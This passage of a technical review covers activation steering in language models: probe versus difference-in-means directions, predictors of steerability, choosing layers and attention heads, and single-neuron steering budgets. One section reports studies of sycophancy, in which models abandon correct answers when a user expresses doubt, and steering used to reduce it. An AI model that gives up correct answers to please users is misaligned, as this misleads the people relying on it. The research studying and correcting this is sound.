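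Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested 14 directions along this path for truthfulness and positive sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For a fair comparison, they set each direction's dose so that it changed the model's predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same small amount. The best probes used a λ close to the average variance per dimension and ranked 96–98% of pairs correctly, compared with 60–89% for the difference in means. The best steering directions used a λ at least ten times the average variance. In a wider test over ten depths, they found that in 59 of 60 combinations of depth, model and concept, the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference in means as the best probe was.

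For truthfulness, a strong probe direction had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference in means at the same side effect. Much of the loss arose because the probe directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.25–0.46 with the difference in means, and could be applied only 1.3–1.5 times as strongly before reaching the same limit on side effects.

The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, and a direction between the two steered 27–56% better. But Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from long review excerpts and steered on short ones that ended with an extra phrase. When they used the same texts to compute the directions and to test steering, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. Their steering scores also measure shifts in the relative probability of answers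 or words, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the model gives a different answer.

Probes intended for steering should be trained with heavy regularisation, which penalises large weights. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compared probes with a direction found by intervening on the model. An unregularised probe was 85–90° from that direction, and so almost unrelated to it, while a regularised one was 26–29° away. These were regression probes, which predict a continuous quantity, so the exact angles may not apply to yes-or-no concepts.

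Probe weights also depend more on the choice of training examples than the difference in means does. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine similarity between these two was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in another, compared with 0.99 for the difference in means.

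The choice between logistic regression and difference in means sometimes hardly matters. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the two methods gave almost the same direction for compassion, with cosines of 0.98 and 0.99 in two models. For honesty in Qwen, where the classes overlapped more, the cosine fell to 0.80. The paper suggests that logistic regression may be preferable in such harder cases. But that argument is about classification, and Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness results suggest the opposite for steering.

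An accurate probe doesn't show that steering will work at all. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a probe detected one type of failure in a medical model with more than 80% accuracy, but steering along probe directions lowered exam accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained a probe that was over 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering at early layers had no effect. He argues that for steering to work, a concept also has to line up with the unembedding matrix. Across 24 pairs of concepts in five models, he measured how often the logit lens ranked the correct answer first at the best layer. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Part of the correlation comes from concepts that scored near zero on both measures. Without them,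 it fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed above 0.8 in the larger ones.

### Behaviours and inputs that resist steering

Difference in means can also fail, and an average score can hide the failures. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) published the first large study, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They computed a vector for each of 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of which test whether a model expresses a particular personality trait or opinion, and applied the vectors to Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They added each vector at seven strengths, using multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. For each strength, they measured the logit of the intended answer minus the logit of the other answer. They then fitted a straight line to this difference as a function of the multiplier, and defined steerability as the line's slope.

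The slope varied widely between questions in the same dataset. For some questions it was negative, so steering made the intended answer less likely, and in several datasets this happened for almost half of the questions. The average slope can still be positive in such cases. For example, if half the slopes are +3 and half are −1, the average is +1.

Some of the variation came from the question format. Tan and colleagues randomised whether the intended answer was labelled A or B, so the labels should have cancelled out of the vector. Steering still worked better for one label than for the other, and the favoured label differed between datasets. Balancing the training examples is therefore a useful precaution but not a complete solution, and researchers should also check the results separately for each label.

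In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on Llama 2 with 36 of these behaviours. Steering moved the model's answers in the wrong direction on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% between datasets. They also computed each vector from seven kinds of prompt, with or without instructions, worked examples and a completed answer. These vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but steered about equally well on average. A dataset that produced poor steering with one kind of prompt tended to do so with the others, so rewriting the prompts is unlikely to help.

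Two properties of the training activations, both computable before any steering, predicted which datasets would work. The first is directional agreement, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation difference within each pair. The second is d′, the distance between the two classes along the steering vector relative to their spread along it. Datasets with higher values had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

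### The signal-to-noise ratio

The measure d′ considers only the spread along the steering vector. A signal-to-noise ratio can instead count the spread in every dimension:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (V⁺ + V⁻)

Here ‖μ‖ is the length of the difference in means, and V⁺ and V⁻ are the variances of the two classes, summed over all dimensions.

Suppose the difference in means has length 2 and each class has a total variance of 1. The ratio is 4 / (1 + 1) = 2. If we add a hundred dimensions that are unrelated to the concept and together contribute a variance of 10 to each class, the ratio falls to 4 / (11 + 11) ≈ 0.18. The separability of the classes along the true direction, measured by d′, does not change because none of the new variance lies along it.

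The extra variance matters because nobody knows the true direction in advance. With *n* examples per class, the error in each class average has an expected squared length of V/*n*, and the errors of the two averages add up when one is subtracted from the other. If nearly all of this error is perpendicular to the true direction, the expected cosine between the estimated and true directions is about

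cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + 1/(n × SNR))

With 50 pairs and a ratio of 2, the squared error is 2/50 = 0.04, compared with a squared signal of 4, so the cosine is about 0.995, an angle of 6°. With a ratio of 0.18, the squared error is 22/50 = 0.44 and the cosine falls to about 0.95, an angle of 18°. The estimated vector still points mostly in the right direction, but its component in irrelevant dimensions is 0.31 of its length, and steering pushes the model along that component too. Raising the cosine to 0.995 at this ratio would take 550 pairs.

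The same formula with *n* = 1 gives the typical agreement between a single pair and the true direction. In this example, this agreement falls from 0.82 to 0.39, which explains why directional agreement and the signal-to-noise ratio tend to rise and fall together.

The calculation treats the two members of each pair as independent. But a sentence and its translation share features such as topic and tone, and subtracting one activation from the other cancels what they share. Matched pairs therefore give a more precise estimate of the direction than the formula predicts. The ratio doesn't reflect this benefit because it uses the variance of each class separately.

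Braun and colleagues found that vectors computed from 5 to 30 randomly chosen examples varied widely from one draw to the next, while those computed from 200 to 500 examples had cosine similarities above 0.99 with each other. Recomputing the vector from a few random halves of the data is a quick way to check whether there are enough examples.

### How well separation predicts steerability

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested the ratio on six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets, with 26 on personality and opinions, five on truthfulness and seven on safety. At each layer, they used half of the examples to compute the difference in means and four measures of separation. They measured steerability on the other half, as the slope that Tan and colleagues introduced.

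The table gives the correlation between each measure and steerability. The columns for a constant dataset or layer show the correlation after removing average differences between datasets or between layers, to check that these differences do not create it. The last column comes from a separate experiment with artificial data.

| Measure | What it captures | Range over six models | Dataset held constant | Layer held constant | Recovery of true direction (artificial data) |
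|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Gap between averages relative to total spread | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Mean alignment | Agreement of individual pairs with the steering vector | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Manifold capacity | How few random dimensions are enough to keep the classes apart | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Intrinsic dimension | Number of dimensions that the pair differences occupy | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 | −0.42 |

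Over all models, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, accounting for 58% of the variance. Mean alignment correlated almost as strongly, and it was slightly ahead in all six models when Bhattarai and Alhanai correlated ranks instead of values. Both measures are easy to compute from activations already needed for the steering vector, and both did better than the more elaborate geometric measures.

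Part of the correlation may come from the way steerability is measured. A longer difference in means gives a higher signal-to-noise ratio, and it also gave a stronger push at the same nominal dose because the experiment didn't rescale the steering vectors to a standard length. Vector length can't explain the whole correlation, though. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the numerator of the ratio alone on the personality datasets. Its correlation with steerability was 0.60 to 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models but −0.03 and 0.12 in the two Llama models, where the full ratio's correlation was still 0.70 and 0.65.

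Bhattarai and Alhanai used artificial data to show why the ratio works. They made each activation by adding one target feature to 20 to 120 irrelevant ones, drawn from a larger set of overlapping directions, so they knew the true direction. Across 6,000 runs with 400 pairs each, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions. It correlated much less with the number of active irrelevant features (−0.33) and hardly at all with the maximum overlap between features. They conclude that the ratio predicts steerability because it tracks how well the difference in means recovers the true direction.

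That conclusion is plausible but goes a little beyond the experiment. The irrelevant features followed the same distribution in both classes, so the estimate could miss the true direction only through sampling error, and the formula in the previous section already predicts a strong correlation in that case. In a real dataset, if the French examples are all longer than the English ones, the difference in means will include length, and the ratio may be high because the two classes differ so clearly. Sampling error is also unlikely to explain most failures in large datasets, given how stable Braun and colleagues' vectors were with a few hundred examples. A low ratio in a large dataset more likely means that the behaviour has no single consistent direction.

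The experiments measured steerability only from the logits of multiple-choice answers, so the results are little evidence about fluency or behaviour in longer text. All the vectors were differences in means, and the ratio may not predict how well a trained direction steers. The results are also correlational. No experiment tested whether increasing a dataset's separation improves steering, so some other property could be responsible for both. The ratio is best used to decide which candidates to test first, perhaps alongside geometric stability, another proposed predictor. A candidate with a high ratio still needs a dose sweep and a count of the inputs it steers the wrong way.

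### How models respond to small pushes

Separation describes the activations but not what later layers do with them. Perturbation experiments from 2026 pushed an early activation slightly in different directions and measured how far the activation near the end of the model moved.

The experiments covered Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B. Researchers computed differences in means, also called contrastive directions, between English and Mandarin, Python and Haskell, and male and female, using thirty matched prompts per class. On new prompts, they rotated the activation at the last token towards each direction, keeping its length constant. For comparison, they did the same with SAE features and with differences between random pieces of text.

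Very small rotations had almost no effect in any direction, which is called an activation plateau. Contrastive directions left the plateau at much smaller angles than random directions did, while SAE features mostly behaved like random directions. The result held when the researchers added vectors without fixing the length, and when they measured changes in the output probabilities. In Qwen, the internal response was also linked to steering. The share of Mandarin tokens in the output peaked at about 80% at a rotation of around 20°, close to the angle where the internal response peaked.

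One possible explanation is error correction. A network that computes in superposition has to dampen the interference between features without suppressing the features themselves. It should then respond more to a push along one feature than to an equally large push split between two. Further experiments tested this prediction by fitting the boundary of the plateau with the equation

|x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ = 1

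where x and y are the amounts of push along two directions, each scaled so that 1 is just enough on its own. If *p* is 2, an even mixture leaves the plateau at the same total size as either direction alone. If *p* is larger, the mixture has to be bigger.

In Gemma, the average *p* was 2.42 for contrastive directions, 2.28 for strongly active SAE features, and between 2.03 and 2.05 for random directions and principal components. At 2.42, an even mixture of two directions needs to be about 6% larger than a push along one direction. The effect is small, but for contrastive directions it also appeared in five other models. Rotating the directions away from their original positions weakened it.

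These results support using contrastive directions, since the model seems to respond differently to them than to arbitrary ones. They don't prove that error correction is the reason, because the plateaus could also come from a general robustness to unusual activations, unrelated to individual features. A strong response is also not necessarily the intended one, since we can't tell from the distance between two activations whether the model has switched to Mandarin or started to produce nonsense.

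The two experiments on SAE features measured different things, so their results can both be true. A feature can need a large push before the model responds and still have more effect than an equally large mixture of features. Both experiments used SAE features from early layers and selected most of them by how active they were rather than by their effect on the output, so they are weak grounds for ruling out a feature chosen for its effect on the text.

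## Choosing the layer and component to act on

Steering with a direction, such as one for French or for a warmer tone, requires choosing where in the model to add it. Most of the vectors discussed so far were added to the full residual stream at one layer, but people also steer the output of a layer's MLP or of single attention heads. The choice of layer can decide whether steering works at all. In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model towards conscientiousness, one layer at a time. Steering at early layers had almost no effect. Steering at layer 15 made the intended answers more likely, but steering at some other layers made them less likely than with no steering.

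### Heads, MLP outputs and the residual stream

In the usual transformer design, each layer adds its MLP output to the residual stream, so adding a fixed vector to that output is the same as adding it to the stream just after the layer. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 are exceptions because they normalise each component's output before adding it to the stream. The direction of the vector also depends on whether it is computed from recorded MLP outputs or from the whole stream.

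Attention heads are more restrictive. Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering*, who steered parallel answers away from each other, add a vector vⱼ to the output of head *j* before the head's output matrix Wⱼ carries it into the residual stream. The stream therefore changes by

Δh = Wⱼvⱼ

Steering an attention head also adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, but the vector can only lie in directions that the head can write. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the stream has 4,096 dimensions and a head's output has 128. All later layers can still read the change. Steering heads is more specific because the choice of directions is smaller, and because one can spread small changes over selected heads in several layers.

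| Site in one layer | Available directions | First part to read the change | What overwriting the site erases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | Only those the head can write | The same layer's MLP | What the head gathered from the text |
| MLP output | All | The next layer's attention | What the MLP computed at this token |
| Residual stream after the layer | All | The next layer's attention | Everything the model has stored at this token |

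Overwriting is practical for a few heads but rarely for the whole residual stream. Kim, Yang and Jung (2026) used it in *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* to make models follow a user's rules about sharing personal data. When the model should decline a request, they replaced the outputs of selected heads with the average from correct refusals. When it should answer, they added a direction instead, because overwriting might have erased the information it was meant to give, such as a phone number. For Gemma-3-4B and a rule that allowed only contact details, the method reduced wrongly shared answers from 41% to 4% and wrong refusals from 38% to 7%, compared with stating the rule in the prompt. They used probes on the same heads to choose which intervention to apply, so some of the improvement comes from good classification.

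Adding a vector to a head's output doesn't change which tokens the head attends to, and adding the same vector to the residual stream at every token changes this surprisingly little. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so apart from normalisation, the vector contributes the same amount to the head's output whatever the weights are. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found that vectors for refusal act mainly through attention values and MLPs, and hardly through attention patterns. They also found that about 10% of later connections carry most of the effect.

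Changing which tokens attention heads attend to requires a different intervention. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) trained small additions to the attention matrices of every layer, so that the effect depends on the context. This method is closer to fine-tuning than to steering with one vector. With Gemma-2-9B, it scored 1.52 on AxBench, compared with 1.24 for prompting, but the relevance rating fell from 1.80 to 1.58.

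The effect a change can have also depends on how many layers come after it. A change at one token can reach later tokens only through attention in a later layer or through the token the model outputs. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studied trained vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. In the next-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector worked directly on the unembedding and through the last MLP. Accuracy was the same, about 39%, when a vector was trained to enter after that layer's attention. A late vector can therefore still help by favouring certain tokens, but it has little chance to change how the model combines information from the text.

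Steering at an earlier layer leaves more layers to process the change, though those layers may also correct it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports better results in Llama 3.3 70B when steering 41% of the way through the model than at 62%, and suggests this kind of correction as the reason. The researchers chose the layer after seeing the outcomes, so this is weak evidence for any particular depth.

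### Sycophancy in the attention heads

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) compares all three sites for sycophancy. The researchers asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions from the TruthfulQA dataset, then expressed doubt with phrases such as "are you sure?". They measured the sycophancy rate as the share of initially correct answers that became incorrect after this challenge.

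They first trained probes to tell sycophantic replies from steadfast ones. In Gemma, probe accuracy peaked at 99.6% at layer 15 in the residual stream and at 97.3% around layer 10 in the MLP outputs. Only a small group of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, gave high accuracy. They then steered the activations at each site along its probe's weight vector.

| Intervention | Gemma: sycophancy rate | Gemma: accuracy after challenge | Llama: sycophancy rate | Llama: accuracy after challenge |
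|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 42.6% | 51.7% | 37.2% |
| Prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 48.1% | 37.5% | 48.2% |
| Heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 53.6% | 25.0% | 49.3% |
| Heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 39.0% |
| MLP, probe direction | 43.9% | 39.6% | 44.4% | 39.8% |
| MLP, random direction | 42.6% | 45.1% | 44.7% | 42.0% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 46.9% | 44.2% | 39.0% |

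Steering the heads worked best in both models and hardly changed accuracy before the challenge. In Llama's MLP, the probe direction did no better than a random one, even though the probes were accurate. The sycophancy rate changed fairly consistently with steering strength at the heads, but rose and fell irregularly in the MLP and residual stream, where the text sometimes became repetitive. Steering four of Llama's MLP layers at once, at the same strength, cut accuracy before the challenge from 51.8% to 41.5%.

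The result is much more convincing for Llama than for Gemma. Judging from the percentages, the test set probably had about 164 questions, and each model first answered roughly half of them correctly. If so, the drop is about four questions for Gemma and more than twenty for Llama. On two other question sets, head steering lowered the rate by 0.9 to 7.6 points, and on one of them a prompt worked slightly better than steering for Llama.

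The comparison may also be unfair to the residual stream. Its direction came from a probe with thousands of dimensions, which could fit more irrelevant dimensions than a probe on one head. Using a difference in means instead might have narrowed the gap. Genadi and colleagues also tuned the number of heads and the dose.

One proposed explanation for why heads matter here is what they attend to. The heads with the most accurate probes attend mainly to the user's disagreement and the model's own apology, while other heads spread their attention over the whole dialogue. Steering the more focused heads can offset the information they carry forward from the disagreement. Heads would therefore be a good place to steer when a behaviour depends on a particular earlier part of the text, but not necessarily when the target is a general tone.

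### Generative Causal Mediation

Genadi and colleagues selected heads by how well a probe could read sycophancy from them. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) instead selected heads by their effect on whole responses. Their method, GCM, starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "Respond in prose" and "Respond in verse", each followed by the same question. The model answers both, producing one response in prose and one in verse.

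The next step is to run the model on the prose prompt while replacing one head's output with the output it had on the verse prompt. With this replacement in place, one computes how likely the model is to produce each of the two saved responses. The head's score is

score = log P(verse response) − log P(prose response)

Suppose that replacing head A's output gives log-probabilities of −210 for verse and −150 for prose, while replacing head B's gives −200 and −152. Subtracting the prose value from the verse value gives scores of −60 for A and −48 for B, so head B contributes more to the contrast between verse and prose, even though prose remains far more likely in both cases. Heads are ranked by their average score over all pairs, and steering is applied to the top few per cent.

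Testing every head separately is slow, since a model with 40 layers and 40 heads per layer has 1,600 heads. A faster variant, attribution patching, uses the gradient to estimate all the scores from two forward passes and one backward pass. A third variant sets each head's output to zero and needs no verse prompt.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested GCM on three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters and three tasks: writing in verse, criticising a haiku that the user loves, and declining harmless requests. They built 50 pairs per task and compared three steering methods. The first adds the difference in means to the selected heads, the second replaces the heads' outputs with the average from the contrasting prompts, and the third, ReFT, learns the change through training. A response counted as a success only if another language model gave it top marks for the concept, relevance and fluency.

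The table shows success rates for verse and sycophancy, averaged over the three models and over 120 combinations of dose and number of heads. Many of these combinations work poorly, so the figures measure how easily a method works rather than its best result.

| Task | Way of steering | Heads chosen by GCM (full patching) | Heads chosen by probe | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse | Difference in means | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
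| Verse | Overwriting with the average | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Verse | ReFT | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Less sycophancy | Difference in means | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Less sycophancy | Overwriting with the average | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Less sycophancy | ReFT | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

GCM's advantage is clearest for verse when the intervention adds a difference in means. In that setting, heads chosen by probe accuracy were hardly better than random ones. The probe's choices did better when the researchers overwrote the heads instead. Across all tasks and ways of steering, full patching and attribution patching both averaged 0.40, probes 0.34, random heads 0.27 and zeroing 0.26. Attribution patching, the faster variant, is therefore good enough for a first ranking. Careful selection matters much less if one trains the intervention, perhaps because training can compensate for a mediocre choice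 of heads.

These rates come from the prompts used to choose the heads and compute the vectors. On other datasets, success was 20–80% for verse but only 10–30% for sycophancy. The haiku task was also very easy, since steering a random 3% of heads could reach 100% success.

It isn't clear that steering only a few heads protects the rest of the model. Steering all heads at a dose of 1 often worked about as well as steering selected heads at a higher dose. It sometimes harmed fluency and relevance, but it barely reduced scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The smallest sets of heads tended to reduce those scores most, possibly because they need higher doses. GCM considered only attention heads, so these results do not show that heads are better than the residual stream.

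### When the choice of heads makes no difference

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* reports a case where careful selection did not help. The researchers trained a four-layer model with 3 million parameters to solve arithmetic puzzles by combining six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out its search, including where it abandons an attempt, and gets 71% of final answers right.

Steering the attention heads, the MLP outputs or the residual stream did not reliably help, even though probes could predict whether the final answer would be correct. Near the end of the search, the probes had an AUROC of about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Heads seemed the best place to steer because the directions were most consistent there. On 256 test problems, the best results were 5 answers corrected and 3 or 4 spoiled, while steering all heads along probe directions corrected 3 and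 spoiled 7. In a separate test on 512 problems, heads selected by how well they separated correct from incorrect cases had no consistent advantage over random heads.

The selection rule alone probably doesn't explain why head steering reduced sycophancy but didn't improve correctness. Genadi and colleagues also chose heads by separation, and several of the same researchers worked on both studies. The puzzle experiments also included vectors trained directly to make correct answers more likely, and these failed too. Nobody has tried GCM on this task, though, and it is hard to think of two prompts that pose the same puzzle but lead the model to answer correctly in one case and incorrectly in the other.

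The difference between the behaviours is a better explanation. A model that can write both prose and verse only has to be pushed towards one of them, and a model that has already given a correct answer only has to keep it. Solving a puzzle, however, requires finding the right sequence of operations for each new case. A signal that the search is going well may be a result of that work, in which case strengthening it would not supply the missing steps. This matches Bas and Novak's finding that steering shifts traits more easily than it supplies facts.

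The vectors did change the length of the model's search and how often it backtracked. But a tiny model trained on one kind of puzzle may not represent correctness as a large one does, and the researchers compared doses on only 16 validation problems. The result is good evidence that separation can be a poor guide to control, but weaker evidence that no model's correctness can be steered.

### Finding the layer

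Separation is also a popular way to choose layers. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025), for example, intervenes only at layers where the steering vector classifies its own training examples with an F1 score above 0.7. Nguyen and colleagues compared choosing layers by separation with choosing them at random, using six personality tasks and five models. Separation did better than random choice in only 5 of 15 comparisons when they steered one, two or three layers at once. In Qwen2.5 3B, steering the most separable layer lowered the average probability of the intended answer from 64.3% to 61.1%.

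Two proposed alternatives use nearly opposite criteria. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well the difference vectors from separate prompt pairs agree at the last token of the prompt. Layers with high agreement were more likely to steer well. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest agreement cut the number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best result by 39.8% on average. Nguyen and colleagues instead favour layers where the difference vectors are widely spread. They score each layer by the total length of the shortest network of lines that connects all the vectors. This score matched or beat an earlier method in most comparisons, but most gains were small except on one model.

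The results may conflict because Nguyen and colleagues kept the dose fixed and measured multiple-choice probabilities, while Robertson and colleagues searched over doses and scored written answers. Neither selection measure is reliable enough to replace a test, but the evidence better supports using agreement between pairs to narrow a search over written behaviour.

A prompt's effect on each layer can also help researchers choose where to steer. *Steer Like the LLM* measured how much a trait instruction in the prompt changed each layer's own contribution to the residual stream. In 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait, earlier researchers had chosen to steer at the last layer with a large change or the layer just after it.

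Robertson and colleagues found that the best layer depends on the concept and the dose, and *Where to Steer* (2026) found that it also varies between inputs. A layer that suits a difference-in-means vector may not suit SAE features or single neurons, which have their own depth patterns.

### An order of tests

For a new task, the cheapest tests should come first:

1. Compute a difference in means for the residual stream at every fifth layer and try three doses at each. In a 34-layer model this takes about 21 settings. Include a random vector of the same length at each setting. If even this is too expensive, start with the middle layers, those with high agreement between pairs, and the layer suggested by a prompt.
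2. Search the layers around the best result, varying the dose at the same time. A layer that fails at one dose may work at another. If the chosen setting works on new prompts with acceptable side effects, there is no need to look at separate components.
3. Try attention heads if the side effects are too large, or if the behaviour depends on how the model uses an earlier part of the text. Rank the heads by attribution patching and confirm the top ones by full patching, since the approximation is less accurate in the first and last layers. Compare them with the same number of random heads and with all heads at a low dose.
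4. Leave MLP outputs until last. A fixed addition there is usually just another residual direction, and it was the least successful site in the sycophancy study.
5. If nothing has worked, train a vector directly on the desired output at the two or three most promising sites before giving up on a fixed vector.

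## Choosing a single neuron

A neuron's write vector is already in the model's weights, so steering with it doesn't require computing or training a direction. Most neurons are useless for control, but *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) found a few that can individually switch a behaviour.

| Model | Neuron | Usual behaviour | Behaviour when pushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Layer 25, number 347 | Answers English questions in English | Answers them in Chinese |
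| Llama 3.1 8B | Layer 19, number 13312 | Completes "3 + 4 =" with the sum | Writes "3 × 4 = 12" |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Layer 8, number 3742 | Solves simple sums | Declares every sum mathematically impossible |

The language neuron worked on all 12 test prompts, even when the prompt asked for an answer in English only. For comparison, Liu pushed ten random neurons from the same layer equally hard relative to the residual stream, and repeated this comparison for the arithmetic neuron. None of the random neurons switched the behaviour, and the model went on writing fluent English or adding correctly. The language and arithmetic neurons work only when one subtracts their write vectors rather than adding them.

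### Budget, dose and alignment

Pushing a neuron adds tv to the residual stream r, where v is the write vector and t is the dose. Because of normalisation, later layers respond mainly to the direction of r + tv. Liu therefore measures how far a push has turned the stream towards v using the alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between r + tv and v.

The write vector usually starts out almost perpendicular to the stream. The vectors r and tv then form the two shorter sides of a right triangle, and r + tv is the longest side. The alignment is the length of the side along v divided by the length of the longest side:

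alignment = t‖v‖ / √(‖r‖² + t²‖v‖²)

Dividing the top and bottom by ‖r‖ leaves only one variable:

B = ‖r‖ / ‖v‖

g = t / B

alignment = g / √(1 + g²)

B is the coherence budget, the dose at which the push is as long as the stream. Calculating it requires the write vector, taken from the weights, and the typical length of the stream, measured on ordinary text. The variable g is the dose divided by B. The alignment is 0.45 at g = 0.5, 0.71 at g = 1, and 0.89 at g = 2, so each further increase in dose turns the stream less.

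In six models, the measured alignments matched this curve to two decimal places. This mainly confirms that the write vectors start out perpendicular, since the rest of the curve follows from geometry. A few neurons don't start out perpendicular because they are already strongly active relative to their budget, and two of these started at alignments of 0.24 and 0.36. For a starting alignment of c, the formula becomes (c + g) / √(1 + 2cg + g²).

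### The window between switching and collapse

As the dose rises, the behaviour may flip at one alignment, and the text will eventually collapse into repetition or scrambled words at another. A neuron is usable only if the flip comes first:

alignment at flip < alignment at collapse

The language neuron flipped its target behaviour at a dose of 0.32, and the arithmetic neuron flipped its own at 0.3 to 0.4. With both, the text collapsed at 0.84. The neuron that produces the fixed "impossible" reply needed a dose of about 0.6, and its text didn't collapse at any dose tested. Liu counted text as collapsed when fewer than 30% of its pairs of neighbouring words were distinct. For Chinese, which has no spaces between words, Liu measured the variety of characters instead. This check is necessary because a strong enough push on the language neuron produces repeated Chinese characters, which a simple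 language detector counts as success.

To find the collapse point, Liu pushed 24 random neurons in each model until the text collapsed, then divided each neuron's dose at collapse by its budget. The average of these ratios is the model's collapse coefficient.

| Model | Collapse coefficient | Alignment at collapse | Collapse dose if B = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.79 | 0.87 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.65 | 0.86 | 82.5 |
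| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.62 | 0.85 | 81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.46 | 0.83 | 73 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.43 | 0.82 | 71.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.38 | 0.81 | 69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.37 | 0.81 | 68.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 15.5 |

Suppose the residual stream has length 100 and the write vector has length 2, so B = 50. If the behaviour flips at an alignment of 0.6, then g = 0.6 / √(1 − 0.36) = 0.75, and the dose is 0.75 × 50 = 37.5. With the coefficient of Qwen3.5-2B, the text collapses near a dose of 71.5, so doses between 37.5 and about 71.5 are usable. With Gemma's coefficient, it collapses near 15.5, well before the flip, so the same neuron would be useless. Even a flip at 0.32, like that of the language neuron, needs a dose of 16.9, which is slightly too much for Gemma.

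A longer write vector would not help, because doubling its length to 4 halves the budget to 25 and also halves the doses for flip and collapse. The budget explains why tests at a fixed dose can mislead. A dose of 40 is inside the window in the Qwen example, but for a neuron with a budget of 20 it is twice the budget and past the collapse point. That neuron would appear purely destructive, although a dose of 15 would have flipped the behaviour.

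The coefficients are averages, and individual neurons vary considerably. In Qwen3.5-2B the standard deviation is 37% of the mean, so a typical range for the collapse dose in the example is about 45 to 98.

Gemma is probably fragile because one dimension carries most of its residual stream's length. Its participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions carry most of a vector's length, is only 1.1. A push equal to 31% of the total length can therefore be larger than everything outside that dimension. The ratio doesn't predict the coefficient well for other models. Phi-3.5-mini has a ratio of 5.4 and Mistral-7B has 184, yet both tolerate large pushes. For an unfamiliar model, it is safer to push a couple of dozen random neurons and measure the coefficient directly.

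Gemma 3 has a second obstacle, an extra normalisation of the feed-forward output that Llama and Qwen lack. It limits how much raising one neuron's activation can add to the stream. For the four neurons that Liu tested in Gemma 3, the alignment never exceeded 0.19, however high the activation. Adding the write vector directly to the stream avoids this limit, but the text still collapses when the alignment reaches about 0.3.

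The flip can also take time to appear. With the arithmetic neuron, no dose produced a multiplication within the first six tokens, and the product first appeared at the eighth. The language neuron usually acted on the first token, but at an alignment of 0.20 the switch took 96 tokens. A test limited to the next token would therefore reject the arithmetic neuron, and a test on short answers might overestimate the dose the language neuron needs.

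### How much the account predicts

Liu acknowledges that the inequality is close to a definition. If control means changing the behaviour while the text stays coherent, the behaviour has to flip before the text collapses. The account is informative only if we can predict both points before pushing the neuron.

The collapse point is partly predictable. Once someone has measured the coefficient for a family of models, the budget can be calculated from a model's weights and one run on ordinary text. Liu could only roughly estimate the flip from the type of behaviour, and two attempts to improve on that estimate failed. Responses to small doses did not distinguish useful neurons from random ones in the same layer, and a formula based on the curvature of the response did not work across behaviours.

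The main test used 15 neurons from five models that had played no part in developing the account. All were candidates for controlling refusal, so the test provides little evidence about language or arithmetic. Before applying any dose, Liu recorded predictions of each neuron's collapse alignment and whether it would be usable. The predicted collapse alignments were off by 0.14 on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.23. The average error was about 0.07 for neurons in the first 80% of the layers.

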